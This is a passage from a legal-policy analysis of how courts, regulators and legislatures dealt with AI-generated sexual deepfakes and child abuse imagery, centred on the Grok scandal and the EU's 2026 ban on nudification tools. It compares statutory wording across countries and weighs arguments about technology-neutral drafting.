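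Paris prosecutors have pursued a criminal investigation anyway. In February 2026 they searched X's French offices. The investigation had begun a year earlier over X's algorithms and had since widened to Grok. The suspected offences included complicity in possessing and spreading CSAM. Vergnolle cites a March report in *Le Monde* that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If they could prove that, they would have the intent missing from most cases against a supplier. The outcome is unknown.

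Other authorities avoided the question of intent by using laws that regulate businesses. The table gives the main ones.

| Authority | Law | Older than the image generators of 2022? | First formal step | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (United Kingdom) | Online Safety Act 2023 | The Act no, the bill yes | Investigation, 12 January | Open in October, with no provisional finding |
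| European Commission | Digital Services Act 2022 | Its drafting, yes | Formal proceedings, 26 January | Undecided |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | GDPR, in force since 2018 | Yes | Inquiry, 17 February | No decision has come to light |
| Attorney General of California | Unfair-competition, CSAM and deepfake laws | Mostly | Investigation, 14 January | Unclear whether he has sued |
| Communications ministry (Indonesia) | Ministerial regulation of 2020 | Yes | Block, 10 January | Access restored on 1 February, with conditions |

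### X as a platform

Ofcom's case concerns X's role in spreading the pictures. The Online Safety Act requires a platform to assess the risk that users will see illegal content, take proportionate measures against such content and remove it swiftly once aware of it. Intimate-image abuse and CSAM are among the priority categories. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, so they covered the whole episode. Ofcom (2026) opened the investigation on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open.

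The Act has a large gap in how it covers the tools that make these images. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Grok is also available as a service separate from X. A fake nude that somebody makes there and keeps is not content shared between users, so Ofcom could not investigate the making of illegal images on the standalone service. The only rule it could consider there was the one requiring pornography providers to check visitors' ages, which does not protect the woman in the image.

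The Online Safety Act was designed for companies that host what users say to each other, as X did before it had a chatbot. Its drafters did not plan for chatbots that answer one user in private. According to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online*, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 requires chatbots to protect users from illegal content as well.

Ofcom's progress has been slow. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the regulator has narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom had also discovered that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X, but X fixed this quickly and Ofcom made no finding. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and consider X's response before deciding. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue,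 whichever is greater, and in the worst cases ask a court to block the site.

The European Commission's case under the Digital Services Act also concerns X as a platform, but it can cover more of the business because very large platforms must identify and reduce "systemic" risks from both their services and related systems. Vergnolle reports that X had filed three annual risk reports and that none mentioned Grok, although X had built it into the network. One report classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She examined how Grok is integrated with X and found three variants. In her view, Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

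Her argument is persuasive for Grok on X, where the chatbot had an account like any other user, but less obviously so for the separate app. If the Commission accepts it, a platform could not escape its duties by leaving a product out of its reports, and the European law would reach further into the making of images than the British one did. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 over unrelated breaches, so the threat of a fine is real, but Vergnolle also describes intense American pressure on Europe to enforce the Act less.

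### The company that handles the photograph

Data protection law covers making the image as well as sharing it, because turning a recognisable woman's photograph into a nude is processing her personal data. The Irish Data Protection Commission is the EU's lead data protection regulator for X because X has its European base in Dublin. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for the processing, whether it built data protection into Grok's design, and whether it assessed the impact beforehand, as the GDPR requires for risky processing.

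The GDPR, an older law, fits the supplier of an AI tool better than its user. A man who makes a fake on his own phone may rely on the exemption for household activity, but a recital in the regulation's explanatory preamble makes clear that it still applies to companies that provide the means for such activity. A company could therefore be liable for a picture even if the user who made it is not. xAI could argue that it is only a "processor", with lighter duties, because the user decides what to do with the photograph and the company carries it out. That is hard to reconcile with running a general chatbot, since xAI trains it, sets its limits and decides what it will refuse.

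Britain's Information Commissioner began a similar investigation on 3 February. According to Ofcom, it covers X and xAI and the development and use of Grok, including whether the companies had safeguards against harmful manipulated images. The British authorities can therefore examine the standalone service, though through a privacy regulator.

### Blocking the service

Indonesia's communications ministry acted fastest, blocking Grok on 10 January under a 2020 regulation that requires private online services to ensure their systems do not contain prohibited content, spread it or help others spread it. The ministry did not have to prove who had made each picture. Malaysia, whose communications law dates from 1998, blocked Grok the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week. All three restored access after the company promised safeguards, Malaysia on 23 January and Indonesia at the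 start of February.

Nobody else got an answer from X's owner so quickly by legal means. But British and American authorities were pressing the company in the same days, so it is impossible to say whose pressure counted. Blocking Grok also cut off everyone who used it lawfully, and anyone with a virtual private network could get round the block. A ministry that can block a service on its own authority can also do it for worse reasons. In Britain, a court makes that decision, and it may order a block only if that is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm.

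### California and unfair competition

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop making and distributing the images. He had several laws to choose from. California's criminal provisions on CSAM and intimate images raise the usual problem of intent. Its civil statute on sexual deepfakes dates from 2019, and an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026, as the scandal was growing, extended it to people who knowingly help others break it. He could also use the state's much older unfair-competition law.

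San Francisco had already used California's unfair-competition law against nudification websites. In August 2024 its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of sixteen such sites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. The law, whose origins go back to the 1930s, bans any "unlawful" business practice, so a public lawyer can treat a breach of another law as unfair competition. Chiu alleged that the operators broke, or helped others to break, state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, leaked intimate images and CSAM. In June 2025 one operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent injunction. By then ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California.

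This law is attractive because it governs how businesses operate, and a supplier is a business. The court can order the business to stop, and the plaintiff does not need a victim willing to testify. But the claim depends on a breach of some other law. If making a sexual fake of an adult was not unlawful at the time, selling the means to make one may not have been either. The sites in Chiu's suit also advertised what they did, whereas Grok has other uses, such as answering homework questions, so xAI can argue that undressing people was a misuse of a general product. A court would probably look at how easily Grok complied, how long the company let it continue after the first complaints, and whether the company gained from the publicity.

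### The private suits

Several victims have sued xAI. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued it in New York over sexualised fakes of her, including one that she says Grok made from a photograph of her at 14. She argued that Grok was an unsafe product and a public nuisance. xAI sued her in Texas, claiming that its terms of service required her to bring any case there. Other women and teenagers filed proposed class actions in California. Vergnolle notes that one complaint alleges xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails".

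A woman suing as Jane Doe goes further in a complaint filed on 27 August 2026, which Jankowicz (2026) quotes in *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*. A man raped Doe when she was of preschool age, filmed it and distributed the film. She alleges that Grok's training data included images of this abuse and that Grok now produces new ones of her. Her lawyers say that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which searches for CSAM online, has identified AI-made abuse images of her. They also point out that xAI's terms by default treat public posts on X, and Grok's own output, as training data. An image posted on X could therefore help Grok produce new ones.

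These remain allegations. An expert could check the claim that Grok's output shows her by comparing images. The output alone would not prove that xAI trained Grok on the old films, because a user might have supplied an old picture of her with the request. Her lawyers would need xAI's training records for that. If they prove the training allegation, xAI could face a claim much like one over real CSAM, and the proof would be the first clear evidence for the link between training and real victims that Judge Lee looked for in *Anderegg*.

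Jankowicz, an advocate and deepfake victim, argues more broadly that real children were "necessarily" used to make any AI-generated CSAM. She cites a Stanford finding of more than 3,000 suspected CSAM items in a dataset behind Stable Diffusion. That finding does not show what was in Grok's training data, and a model can generate such imagery by combining what it has learnt from lawful pictures of children and of adult nudity. The allegation about Doe is more useful to a court because it concerns a specific victim.

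### Section 230

xAI's most important possible defence in the American suits is Section 230, passed in 1996. It provides that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. X has strong protection when a user uploads a fake that he made elsewhere. The dispute is about who creates a picture that Grok generates.

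The victims argue that xAI is at least partly responsible because its model produces every pixel of the naked body from a sentence the user types. Justice Neil Gorsuch took a similar line at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, when he suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI that writes poetry, because it goes beyond picking and choosing other people's content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover generative AI, though neither their statements nor Gorsuch's remark binds a court.

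xAI can rely on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which the federal appeals court for California held that a site loses immunity when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but not when it merely offers neutral tools. The user chose the woman, uploaded or found the photograph and asked for the nudity, and on that view the illegality is his. This is a respectable argument about a search box, which is the kind of tool the court had in mind. It is much weaker for an image generator. The photograph was lawful until the model changed it, and the part that makes it unlawful, the invented body, came from xAI.

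Plaintiffs may not need to win this point, because a claim that a company designed a dangerous product does not necessarily treat the company as a publisher. The same appeals court accepted this in 2021, in a case about a Snapchat speed filter that allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive too fast. Section 230 also does not bar federal criminal prosecutions. It is unclear whether or how the judges in the Grok cases have addressed the defence.

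### The EU's ban on the tools

Until 2026, EU law treated deepfakes mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the new rules, told Euronews (2026) that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty". The Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, chiefly to simplify it. After the Grok scandal, Parliament and the national governments added a ban on nudification systems to the amendments.

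The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July and came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban itself has applied since 2 December. It adds two prohibited practices to article 5 of the AI Act. Nobody may put on the market, put into service or use an AI system that generates or manipulates:

- realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent";
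- CSAM as the 2011 directive defines it, which includes realistic images of children who do not exist.

Read alone, this would ban almost any capable image generator, since most can be made to produce such material. A further paragraph therefore limits the duty on suppliers. A system is illegal if it is intended to produce the material. It is also illegal if its design makes the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct reported misuse.

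The European rule on safeguards is the one that fits Grok. The English offences on nudification tools and abuse-image generators depend on what someone made or supplied the tool for, and xAI could say that it made a general chatbot. That answer does not help under the European rule if misuse was easy to foresee and the company did too little about it. The preamble lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering, detecting abuse and providing a way to report it. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

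AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, had argued that suppliers who take proper precautions should not be held responsible for other people's misuse, and was particularly worried about open-source developers. The final text addresses much of this concern by taking into account how a supplier released the system, since a developer who publishes a model for download cannot monitor what users do with it. It does not specify how much a developer must do before release to stop a determined user from removing the protections. A company that sells a tool specifically for making nudes of consenting adults must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

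The regulation leaves room for safety testing, unlike American law as NAAG describes it. According to its preamble, national law may permit legitimate attempts to make a model produce CSAM to check that the model complies.

The ban on use is narrower. It covers only a "deployer" who uses a system to make the material, and the AI Act does not count a private person acting for non-professional reasons as a deployer. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague on his phone therefore does not break the ban, and member states have to deal with him under their criminal law.

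The ban would leave out much of what Grok did. The preamble excludes partially nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts, so the ban would not cover a picture in which Grok put a woman in an ordinary bikini, although exposed buttocks or breasts count. In May, similar concerns, partly about Grok's pictures, led a Canadian parliamentary committee to broaden a bill on sexual deepfakes, according to Tech Newsday's *House committee expands deepfake bill to include “nearly nude” images* (2026). The European drafters were more careful about realism. Their test is whether the person looks credible, however absurd the setting, so a fake set in outer space would count, but a physically impossible body would not.

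Penalties go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) says that national market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers, while the Commission's AI Office is responsible for some systems. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, one national regulator said that this division of work was not yet fully defined. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, and information requests under the Digital Services Act to Google, Apple and Meta about nudification apps on their services. It also says that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

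Vergnolle doubts whether Europe needed another prohibition when it had not yet enforced the rules it had. She is right that the Digital Services Act already covered Grok on X, and that X's failure to assess the risk had nothing to do with a missing law. But that Act is about platforms and search engines, and a small website that sells fake nudes to individual customers has no systemic risks to report. The ban adds something for those sites if someone enforces it. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU on the day the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU.

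## What the cases share, and how technology-neutral drafting has fared

The EU's ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026, nine years after a Reddit user gave deepfakes their name. In the meantime, courts and regulators had to work with the laws they already had. The table lists the main legal texts and how long each was in force before a legislature filled its gap.

| Text | Year | Operative words | Result with altered or AI-made images | Years until repair |
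|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, impersonation | 1930 | Misleading someone by posing as another person | Missed most sexual deepfakes | 95 |
| California, images of children | 1977 | A minor "personally engaging in or simulating" sexual conduct | Missed altered and synthetic images | 47 |
| Canada, images of children | 1993 | "visual representation" | Worked | None needed |
| England, images of children | 1994 | "appears to be a photograph" | Worked | None needed |
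| United States, identifiable children | 1996 | "created, adapted, or modified" | Worked | None needed |
| United States, apparent children | 1996 | "is, or appears to be, of a minor" | Supreme Court struck it down in 2002 | 7, through a narrower obscenity law |
| Japan, images of children | 1999 | A child who exists or once existed, as the courts read it | Misses synthetic children | No national repair |
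| United States, obscene images of children | 2003 | "a visual depiction of any kind" | Covers them, but not possession at home in three states | New wording would not help |
| EU, images of children | 2011 | "realistic images of a child" | Worked in Spain | Replacement under negotiation |
| England, images of adults | 2015 | A genuine private sexual photograph | Missed nearly all deepfakes | Nearly 9 |
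| Canada, images of adults | 2015 | "visual recording of a person" | Two acquittals | 11 |
| Australia, civil penalties | 2018 | "depicts, or appears to depict" | Worked | None needed |
| Australia, federal offence | 2018 | "private sexual material" | Prosecutors doubted that it applied | 6 |
| South Korea, images of adults | 2020 | Editing a person's image or voice for distribution | Covered sharing, missed private making and viewing | 4 |

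The last column can mislead because the gap in Italy's 1930 article hurt hardly anyone until convincing fakes existed. From late 2017, England took a little over six years to cover fakes of adults, Italy almost eight and Canada eight and a half. South Korea had an offence within two and a half years but took more than four further years to close its gaps.

England's 1994 definition for images of children has outlasted the one Parliament wrote for adults 21 years later, when it could have copied the older wording. A statute's age therefore does not explain whether it worked. A likelier explanation is that legislators worried about any realistic picture of a child, but when writing about adults they were thinking of one typical offender, a former partner with genuine photographs.

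### The four situations in December 2026

| | A: invented child, image kept at home | B: real child's photograph altered | C: adult's photograph altered and sent to others | D: supplying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Crime to make an obscene image; the Seventh Circuit protects keeping it at home | Crime | Crime to publish online if it looks real and the publisher caused or intended harm | No specific offence |
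| England and Wales | Crime to make or possess | Crime | Crime to make or share | Crime for nudification tools; the offence on child-image generators may not have started |
| Canada | Crime, with a possible exception for a solitary maker | Crime | Crime to share if likely to pass for a recording; no crime to make | No specific offence |
| Australia | Probably a crime | Crime | Crime to send online, civil penalty for posting; making is a matter for the states | Outside the intimate-image laws, which cover posting and sending |
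| South Korea | Probably a crime, with a five-year minimum | Crime, but the heavier child law requires a sexual act | Crime to make, share, keep or watch | Outside the deepfake offence |
| EU law | Countries may exempt a private maker | Countries must punish it | Countries must punish publication by June 2027 | Ban on tools built for this or lacking safeguards |

These legal systems are most consistent on altered photographs of real children, though *Gerber* in California and Japan's national Act leave gaps even there. Most now punish sharing a realistic fake of an adult, but they differ on whether to punish only making one.

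The differences are widest in Situation A. A man in Seoul could face at least five years in prison for the same picture that a man in Wisconsin could keep at home without facing a federal charge. Only England and the EU have written rules aimed directly at suppliers, both in 2026.

### The words that decided cases

The main noun in a statute's definition mattered most. Canada offers something close to a controlled comparison, because its Criminal Code used "visual representation" for images of children and "visual recording" for images of adults. Men charged over deepfakes of children pleaded guilty, while both men who went to trial over fakes of adults were acquitted on that charge.

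New Zealand may face the same problem. Equality Now's *Deepfake Image-Based Sexual Abuse, Tech-Facilitated Sexual Exploitation and the Law*, a women's-rights briefing based on research up to September 2023, suggests that New Zealand's offence may cover deepfakes because it includes recordings made in any medium with any device. Canada's phrase "made by any means" was just as broad, but it did not help the prosecution because the image still had to be a recording. Graham's *Fake Images, Real Harm* (2025) argues that New Zealand needs a distinct offence, and the Canadian acquittals support that argument.

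Phrases such as "appears to" worked because they made a picture's origin irrelevant. A jury can decide what a picture appears to show by looking at it, without evidence about software. South Africa reached much the same result with an offence that covers intimate images whether "real or simulated". Such wording was less rare than Equality Now suggests. Its own notes describe provisions of this kind in Australia, Scotland, South Africa and Virginia, although it says that only two of the jurisdictions it studied protected people from altered images.

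The words "his or her breasts" in Canada's statute and "personally" in California's weakened both laws by requiring the naked body to belong to the person whose face appeared. The drafters probably could not see why anyone would combine one person's face with another's body.

Each statute's verb determined whom it covered. England's "make" easily covered people who used image generators, but "record, take or capture" in New South Wales did not.

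Requirements about purpose caused a different problem, which had little to do with AI. England's requirement of intent to cause distress also failed victims whose real images were leaked, and South Korea's requirement of intent to distribute protected people who made images for private use, whatever tools they used.

### Wording, constitutions and the wrong defendant

Better drafting could have prevented only some of these failures. In Canada, the wording of the statute did not cover the image. In *Anderegg*, the statute covered the imagery, but the Constitution barred the charge. In the Grok affair, most of the offences assume a defendant who wanted a particular picture of a particular person, so they targeted the wrong party.

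Drafters can fix a failure of wording, as Canada did by adding a new noun. Bennett Moses (2007) notes in *Recurring Dilemmas* that when technology changes after a law has passed, legislators may be at fault for responding too slowly even if they made no mistake at the start. This does not fully excuse England and Canada, because officials in both countries already knew that people doctored pictures, and AI turned a small gap in the law into a large one.

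Different wording would not have saved the possession charge against Anderegg, since the statute already covered "a visual depiction of any kind". Neutral wording can also increase the constitutional risk. The phrase "appears to be" has worked in England for three decades but made the American clause of 1996 unconstitutional. Only new evidence or a new Supreme Court ruling could remove that constitutional obstacle. *Gerber* involved both a wording problem and a constitutional one, and California's legislators could fix only the wording.

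Even a perfect definition of the image does not help when the law targets the wrong party. The laws that best fitted xAI regulate how businesses behave, and some of them are older than the image generators. Fedorczyk argues that the root causes of sexual deepfakes will persist as long as criminal law and technology regulation operate separately. The Grok investigations support her argument, since the criminal offences fitted the users and the regulatory laws fitted the supplier.

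### Testing the theory of technology neutrality

European policymakers adopted technology neutrality as a principle for telecommunications and the internet around the turn of the century. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, objected that its supporters used the term in several different senses. A review of his later work, published on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, separates two of them. In the first, which Reed calls "technology indifference", a rule applies equally well to an activity whatever device someone uses. In the second, legislators want their rules to treat technologies alike and to keep working when new ones arrive. Canada's 2015 definition was indifferent to devices, since film and phone cameras both make recordings, but it stopped working once people could make realistic pictures without recording a scene.

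Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, describes a trade-off in which laws that abstract more from today's devices should last longer but may leave people less certain about what they cover. He recommends combining abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically. The child-image laws are something of an exception, because England's 1994 definition has been both durable and reasonably certain. The trade-off applies better to words that call for a moral judgment. Denmark's "improperly" and Australia's exception for material that a reasonable person would find acceptable will probably survive any change in software, but they give satirists little advance guidance on what is legal.

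Bennett Moses gives a stronger reason to doubt that neutral drafting can make a law future-proof. She imagines a rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes. A fairer rule would set a stopping distance and leave the method open, but it would still penalise a car that protected people by bouncing harmlessly off whatever it hit. Each step up in generality allows more inventions, until the law requires everyone to act to preserve human life, which is too vague to guide a car maker. She advises drafting at the most general level at which the rule still works.

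Laws on intimate images fit on the same sort of ladder. A legislature can forbid sharing secret recordings, then any recordings, then any realistic depictions, and then forbid any sexual use of someone's likeness. At the top is a duty to respect other people's sexual dignity, which no jury could apply consistently. Canada began with recordings and moved up to realistic depictions in 2026. The legal charity LEAF wanted to go a step higher, at the risk of covering satirical cartoons. How far up the ladder a rule still works is therefore partly a political question about free expression, which skilled drafting cannot settle.

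Her article also supports the claim that neutral laws contain unstated assumptions from the time they were written. Nobody in 1800, she notes, would have thought to define "mother" in case one woman might someday carry another's genetic child. "Recording of a person" similarly assumes that a woman cannot appear naked in a photograph unless she was naked in front of a camera. Unlike the assumption about motherhood, this one could have been disproved by anyone with scissors and glue. The record therefore confirms that such assumptions exist, and suggests that legislators could find more by asking what people already do by hand.

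Her remedy for shorthand words has mixed support. She suggests either spelling out what a word like "document" stands for, or defining a general term and adding examples that do not limit it. England took the first approach when it extended "photograph" to anything that appears to be one. Canada listed photographs, film and video as examples in 2015, but examples cannot widen a noun that is too narrow.

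Bennett Moses also wants legislatures to leave detail to expert agencies, which can update rules faster. Australia's eSafety Commissioner is a fair example of what an agency can do under a broad definition. But an agency has no power outside the field the legislature gave it. Bennett Moses gives the example of a vehicle-safety agency that cannot regulate other forms of transport. Ofcom ran into this limit in 2026 with Grok's standalone service.

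Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, calls the principle often self-defeating, with American copyright law as his case study. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, sums up his four complaints:

- Legislators cannot predict what it will cost to apply old rules to new inventions.
- The edges of a neutral law stay blurred for too long, because everyone assumes that it needs no updating.
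- Judges reach different results depending on whether they look at how a technology works or at what it produces.
- Neutrality tends to favour established businesses over newcomers.

The complaint about judges fits the disagreement over synthetic images well. In 2002 the US Supreme Court considered how a picture was made and found no abused child, while an English jury considers only what the picture looks like. The complaint about blurred edges fits Canada, where nobody tested the 2015 definition against a fake until 2025. The complaint about established businesses is hard to apply, since sexual abuse imagery involves no competition that the law ought to protect.

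Greenberg would write laws for known technologies and let courts and agencies decide how far those laws extend to new ones. Linford replies that each category would then have its own unclear boundary. The specific offences on deepfakes support him, since it is unclear whether South Korea's covers likenesses generated from scratch and whether Italy's covers ordinary photo software with AI functions.

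The American law professor Paul Ohm defends technology-specific laws on democratic grounds, arguing that a law tied to one technology forces legislators to return and debate it again. South Korea's legislators returned to theirs after four years and Canada's after eleven. But the Telegram scandal brought the Korean legislators back, and they rewrote the text too quickly for much debate. A review date in the statute would serve Ohm's purpose more reliably.

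Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes the boldest case for leaving the old law alone. He argues that general rules on injury, fraud and property can usually absorb a new technology if judges clarify how they apply, since a robbery is the same wrong whether the robber carries a sword or a 3D-printed gun. Special rules, he argues, age badly. Minnesota, for example, once required licensed attendants for lifts, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. He also warns that specific laws tend to regulate one method and leave nearly identical conduct untouched, which fairly describes Italy's offence.

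His main examples are defamatory chatbots, accidents with self-driving cars and deceptive web design. These mostly fall under civil law, where judges may extend a rule by analogy and defendants risk losing money rather than going to prison. Civil law is also a poor fit for many sexual fakes. Defamation generally requires a false statement that people might believe, so labelling an image as fake can defeat the claim. A claim for publishing private facts requires the material to reveal something true. The best evidence for his view is that general words such as "make" in English law adapted well. But legislators wrote most of the definitions that worked, and some of them had computers in mind.

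### Stretching the old law or writing a new one

Bennett Moses favours judges who interpret statutes according to their purpose, since they are more likely to reach the result that legislators would have chosen had they foreseen the technology. Leenes, a Dutch professor of regulation, recalls that his country's Supreme Court once applied an old property offence to electricity. The court reasoned that the offence protected people's assets, and that electricity, like other assets, has value and can pass from one person to another. German judges refused to treat electricity as a thing that someone could steal, and the legislature created a separate offence in 1900.

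A law's purpose does not always favour the prosecution, as *Gerber* showed. A law may also have several purposes, and the judge then has to choose among them.

Courts are not obviously faster either. A judge can settle a question in an afternoon, but only after police have found a suspect and prosecutors have risked a charge. Parliaments moved quickly once they decided to act. Canada's took about six months from bill to royal assent, and it passed the bill about three months after the Halifax acquittal. Most of the delay came earlier, while governments waited for proof that a gap existed. Finding gaps in advance requires people whose job is to look for them. The Jotwell review cites England's Fraud Act 2006, which made the offence depend on the fraudster's intention because online fraudsters rarely know what their victims believe. That change relied on the Law Commission, which also did the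 groundwork for England's 2023 offences on intimate images but has limited time and money.

Fair notice is a stronger objection to courts stretching old statutes. A court applies its broad reading to the defendant in front of it, whereas a new offence covers only later conduct. A court also cannot add an exception for satire, a lower penalty for teenagers or a defence for researchers. After English courts extended "make" to cover downloading, sentencing guidelines had to undo much of the effect.

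New statutes have their own costs. Some of the new definitions are narrower than the harm, as the arguments about labels and bikinis showed.

Proposing a new law can also weaken an existing one. Both Canadian judges who acquitted relied partly on bills that Parliament had not passed, and the Interpretation Act did not prevent this. A government that suspects a gap in the law therefore helps defendants in pending cases if it says so publicly, but leaves victims to find out at trial if it says nothing.

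### Drafting practices and their costs

The record supports several practices, though none is free.

- Define the picture by what it shows or appears to show, whatever its origin. Such wording is broad enough to catch satire and art, so it needs exceptions, and American law also requires proof of obscenity if the child is invented.
- Write "created" or "generated" beside "altered", as Victoria did. Prosecutors may then have no original photograph to compare with the fake, and a defendant can claim that the likeness is a coincidence.
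- Refer to a person "depicted as nude" instead of to "her" body. This breaks the link with a real body, so legislators usually add a test of realism to keep out cartoons, and that test brings back the argument about labels.
- Mention AI only as an example or in a note, as Australia did. The cost is small, but defence lawyers may argue that other offences, which do not mention AI, exclude it.
- Deal separately with making, possessing, sharing, threatening and supplying. Otherwise a single verb such as "distribute" decides everything. Punishing someone who makes a picture and shows it to nobody is the hardest part to justify. Graham accepts that an offence needs both serious harm and the lack of another remedy that works as well, and she thinks that making intimate deepfakes without consent meets this standard.
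- Base the ordinary offence on lack of consent and save motive for the serious version. This relieves victims of having to prove what a man was thinking, but it also covers thoughtless teenagers, so police and prosecutors need lighter options.
- Judge suppliers by what they designed and which safeguards they used. The EU's rule does this and can reach a general chatbot, at the price of uncertainty for small developers who cannot tell in advance what a regulator will call "adequate".
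- Set a date for reviewing the definition, as Koops's advice on periodic evaluation implies. Legislators have little time, and a review that finds a gap gives defendants something to quote until the amendment passes.
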